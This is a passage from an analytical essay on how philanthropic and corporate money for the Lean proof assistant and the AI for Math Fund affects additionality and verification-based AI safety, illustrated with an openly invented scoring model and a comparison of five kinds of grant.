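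Without the philanthropic money, Lean would more likely have developed more slowly and been shaped by whichever company employed its main developers. De Moura works at Amazon, so Amazon might have paid for the parts it needed for software. Mathematicians would probably have waited longer for a way to write papers in Lean. AI companies might have turned to Isabelle or Rocq, or spent some of their own money fixing Lean. The donors therefore seem to have bought faster development and a Lean that suits mathematicians.

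The AI for Math Fund tries to choose projects that would not happen without its money. It used to describe them as projects that "no one academic or industry lab has the incentive to do", according to the Human Computation Institute. In its 2026 announcement, Renaissance Philanthropy describes them only as "unlikely to be undertaken by any single academic or industry lab". Even projects that fit the newer description could produce tools that would have existed anyway, because several competing labs can together produce what no single lab set out to build.

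The fund could cheaply test whether its grants mattered by checking what happened to the submissions it rejected. It turned down about 250 of the first 280, some of which were presumably almost as good as the winners. If most of these near misses went ahead with other money, the winners probably would have too. If most stalled, the fund would have good evidence that its grants mattered.

### Why companies underpay for what they share

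Lean and Mathlib are free, and one company's use of them doesn't leave less for anyone else. Economists call such things public goods, and markets tend to produce too few of them. Suppose a change that makes Lean faster costs $1 million to develop and would save each of five companies $400,000. Together they would save $2 million, but a company that paid for the work alone would lose $600,000, so each has a reason to wait for another to pay.

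Harmonic's contribution fits this pattern. In *Powering the Future of MSI with Inaugural $300,000 Donation to Lean FRO*, Harmonic calls Lean's verification system the backbone of its mission and says that Aristotle relies on Lean to check its answers. The gift is 0.25% of the $120 million in funding that Harmonic announced in *Announcing Our Series C Funding As We Build Momentum Towards Mathematical Superintelligence*. Gerko's $5 million for the FRO supports five engineers for three years, or about $330,000 per engineer per year if it pays for nothing else. At that rate, Harmonic's gift would cover one engineer for about 11 months.

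If one of the five companies grew until the faster Lean saved it $1.2 million, it would gain by paying the whole cost, and the other four would get the improvement for free. Amazon may have reached this point. Computer Weekly's *AWS bets big on Lean programming language to bring mathematical guarantees* describes Amazon's support for the Lean FRO as substantial and long-term.

Amazon Science also credits Lean with a pivotal role in the development of AI reasoning, and calls generating Lean proofs "a key method" for training models that make fewer errors. Amazon has reason to praise a tool it has just paid for, and models that reason in ordinary language have reached similar results. But if Amazon is even partly right, other AI companies have gained a great deal from software that philanthropists paid to maintain, and could afford to contribute more.

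Few companies that use Lean appear to have helped fund its development. Convergent Research's list of funders includes Amazon Web Services, Harmonic and the OpenAI Foundation, but not Anthropic or Google, though both have built some of their best-known mathematical results on Lean. The OpenAI Foundation's money may have gone to one of Convergent's projects in another science. Companies also help in other ways. Google DeepMind supports CSLib, and OpenAI reported three serious kernel bugs.

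Companies pay most readily for work that solves their own problems. Amazon needs Lean to handle large software proofs, so it has good reason to fund work on automation and speed. Companies are less likely to pay for Mathlib reviewers. Anthropic's agents formalized Fermat's Last Theorem without waiting for Mathlib's maintainers to approve the code. A company that can produce a library several times the size of Mathlib may see little reason to fund reviewers who can spend a week discussing one definition.

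Yet careful definitions allow outsiders to believe the companies' results. When Anthropic published its proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, Lean's comparator tool could confirm that the theorem matched the statement already in Mathlib. Without that statement, other mathematicians would first have had to examine Anthropic's own version of it. A company can't easily buy this kind of trust, which is valuable because it comes from people who don't work there.

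Independent kernels raise the same problem. An AI company benefits when a checker that outsiders trust accepts its proofs, but a checker that depends on one company for its budget would look less independent. Companies could fund these checkers through a shared foundation, as they do for Linux, and the Lean FRO originally planned to set one up.

Donors can discourage companies from contributing, because a company has little reason to pay for something a philanthropist will fund anyway. A donor worried about this could offer to match what companies give. The Lean FRO's timeline lists further support from XTX Markets after Amazon's gift, so the FRO has both philanthropic and corporate funding for now. Sloan and Simons had less reason to worry about discouraging companies in 2023, because Amazon and Harmonic gave only in 2026, once Lean had become far more useful to them. A dollar given to Lean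 in 2023 therefore probably paid for more work that would otherwise have gone unfunded than a dollar given now.

### When does a grant speed up the right things?

Additionality alone doesn't show that a grant helps safety, since a grant can make a large difference to something dangerous. The philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed speeding up protective technologies relative to dangerous ones, a principle now often called differential technology development. A grant can meet this standard even if it speeds up some dangerous work, as long as it speeds up protective work more.

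Engineers can use an AI prover to verify a cryptographic library, and a company can use the prover's training methods to make its general-purpose models more capable. It therefore matters who can use a grant's results. The fund requires its winners to publish everything, but a published dataset of a million proofs is much more useful to a company with thousands of graphics processors than to a hospital's software team.

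A calculation with invented numbers shows how these two factors interact. Suppose a tool scores 100 points if it wouldn't otherwise exist and everyone uses it for protection. The part of its output that only AI companies can use counts against it at the same rate, because they use it to build more capable models. Suppose also that the grant costs 10 points whatever happens, because the team would otherwise have done some other useful safety work. With additionality a and a company-only share s, the score is:

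100 × a × (1 − 2s) − 10

| Additionality | 20% only companies can use | 40% only companies can use | 60% only companies can use |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | −4 | −8 | −12 |
| 50% | +20 | 0 | −20 |
| 90% | +44 | +8 | −28 |

In the first column, the grant is harmful at 10% additionality and helpful at 50%. At 50% additionality, the effect falls from a gain of 20 points in the first column to a loss of 20 in the last. In the last column, where the grant mainly helps AI companies, higher additionality makes the grant more harmful.

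The result depends heavily on how much harm company-only use does. Someone who thinks better mathematical AI poses no danger would count that harm as zero, and a grant in the last column would then come out ahead if its additionality were above 25%. Critics who expect better mathematical AI to hasten an intelligence explosion would put the harm far below −1 per point. The calculation leaves out the value of new mathematics, which is the donors' main reason for giving. It also overstates the protective benefit by counting everything that companies can't monopolize as protective, when some of it will go to textbooks or number theory.

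### Five kinds of grant

The table rates the kinds of work donors could support on the same two questions. The ratings are rough judgments from the evidence so far and could change quickly.

| Grant | Who else pays | Additionality now | Share only companies can use |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Independent kernels | Volunteers; companies that find bugs during other work | Medium, and high for verified kernels | Low |
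| Specification tools | Start-ups, mostly for their own products | High for open tools | Low |
| Program verification | Start-ups, Amazon and governments | Falling, but high for free software | Low |
| Datasets | AI companies, which can generate their own | Low, except for tests written by experts | High |
| New provers | Start-ups and large AI companies | Low | Medium to high |

People write Lean kernels for fun or to learn, and the Lean Kernel Arena has many entries, so new ones may appear without grants. But a hobbyist can stop maintaining a kernel at any time, and an out-of-date kernel may still have a bug that others have fixed. Donors could pay for the slower work that volunteers tend to avoid, such as proving a kernel correct, responding to security reports and keeping a second design up to date for ten years. AI companies would benefit, as would everyone else who relies on Lean.

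Companies are already investing in specifications. Pramaana Labs, for example, employs experts to turn tax rules into formal statements, but it has little reason to share them with competitors. Many hospitals could use a public specification of a drug pump's safety limits, or a tool that shows a nurse the strangest behaviour a draft specification would allow, but few people would pay for either. An open specification also remains useful whichever company ends up with the best prover.

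For program verification, the answer depends on who owns the software. A bank will pay to verify code that moves its money, so it is a natural customer for Axiom or &Truth. Much of the code that everyone relies on is free, and its maintainers often can't pay for verification. CNA reports that researchers recently found critical bugs in PHP, a free programming language used by many websites, which set off a global rush to patch them. Better AI will help both attackers and defenders find more such bugs. A donor who pays to verify a widely used free library is unlikely to be replacing a commercial customer, and the published proofs protect everyone who uses it. Signal Shot, the public effort to verify the Signal messaging protocol, is a model for this.

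The case for funding datasets has changed the most. When XTX gave Numina €3 million, a hundred thousand formal problems and proofs were a valuable addition. AI agents now write more Lean in a few weeks than Mathlib's contributors wrote in years, so a donor who pays for quantity is buying something machines can produce at low cost. High-quality data is still scarce. Researchers can use Kevin Buzzard's expert-written statements and the audit of faulty benchmarks to test whether an AI system has understood the mathematics, and small teams can do this without much computing. Grants for this kind of data are therefore more like grants for specification tools than grants for training data.

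New provers are the weakest case for a donor who cares about safety. By the table's ratings, such a grant might have 10% additionality and a 60% company-only share, which gives a score of −12 in the calculation above. Ten of those 12 points are lost because the team didn't do safety work, and only two because the grant made AI companies stronger. Redundant prover grants therefore look more like a waste of talent than a danger. A grant might still be worthwhile if it gave academics a good open prover they could study and run themselves. But that need has also shrunk. Leanstral, an open-source AI agent designed for Lean, was released in March 2026, according to the Lean FRO's timeline, and Numina's best agent now runs on Anthropic's Claude Code.

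### Money given for safety in the first place

Donors and governments can also pay for verification-based safety directly. The UK's Safeguarded AI programme, run by the public research funder ARIA, set out to support mathematics and software for describing the world, AI systems that would use those descriptions to produce proofs, and trials in real industries. Its aims are much closer to the three parts of guaranteed safe AI than the AI for Math Fund's are.

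As companies build better provers, public money for a specialized prover adds less to what would exist anyway. Research on world models and specifications becomes more useful, because strong provers are available to work with them. None of the start-ups in the table above has announced a sound model of a power grid or of how people respond to a machine. A programme planned before the commercial boom therefore has good reason to move money from provers to world models.

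Direct safety grants carry a different risk, that the research won't work. Suppose a grant for world models has 90% additionality and only 10% of its output is useful to AI companies alone, but the research has just a one-in-five chance of producing anything usable. On the same invented scale, its expected score is 0.2 × 72 − 10, or about +4. A grant for a second kernel, with 50% additionality and 20% of its output useful to AI companies alone, would score +20 if it were certain to work. The world-model grant would need a better than 40% chance of success to score higher.
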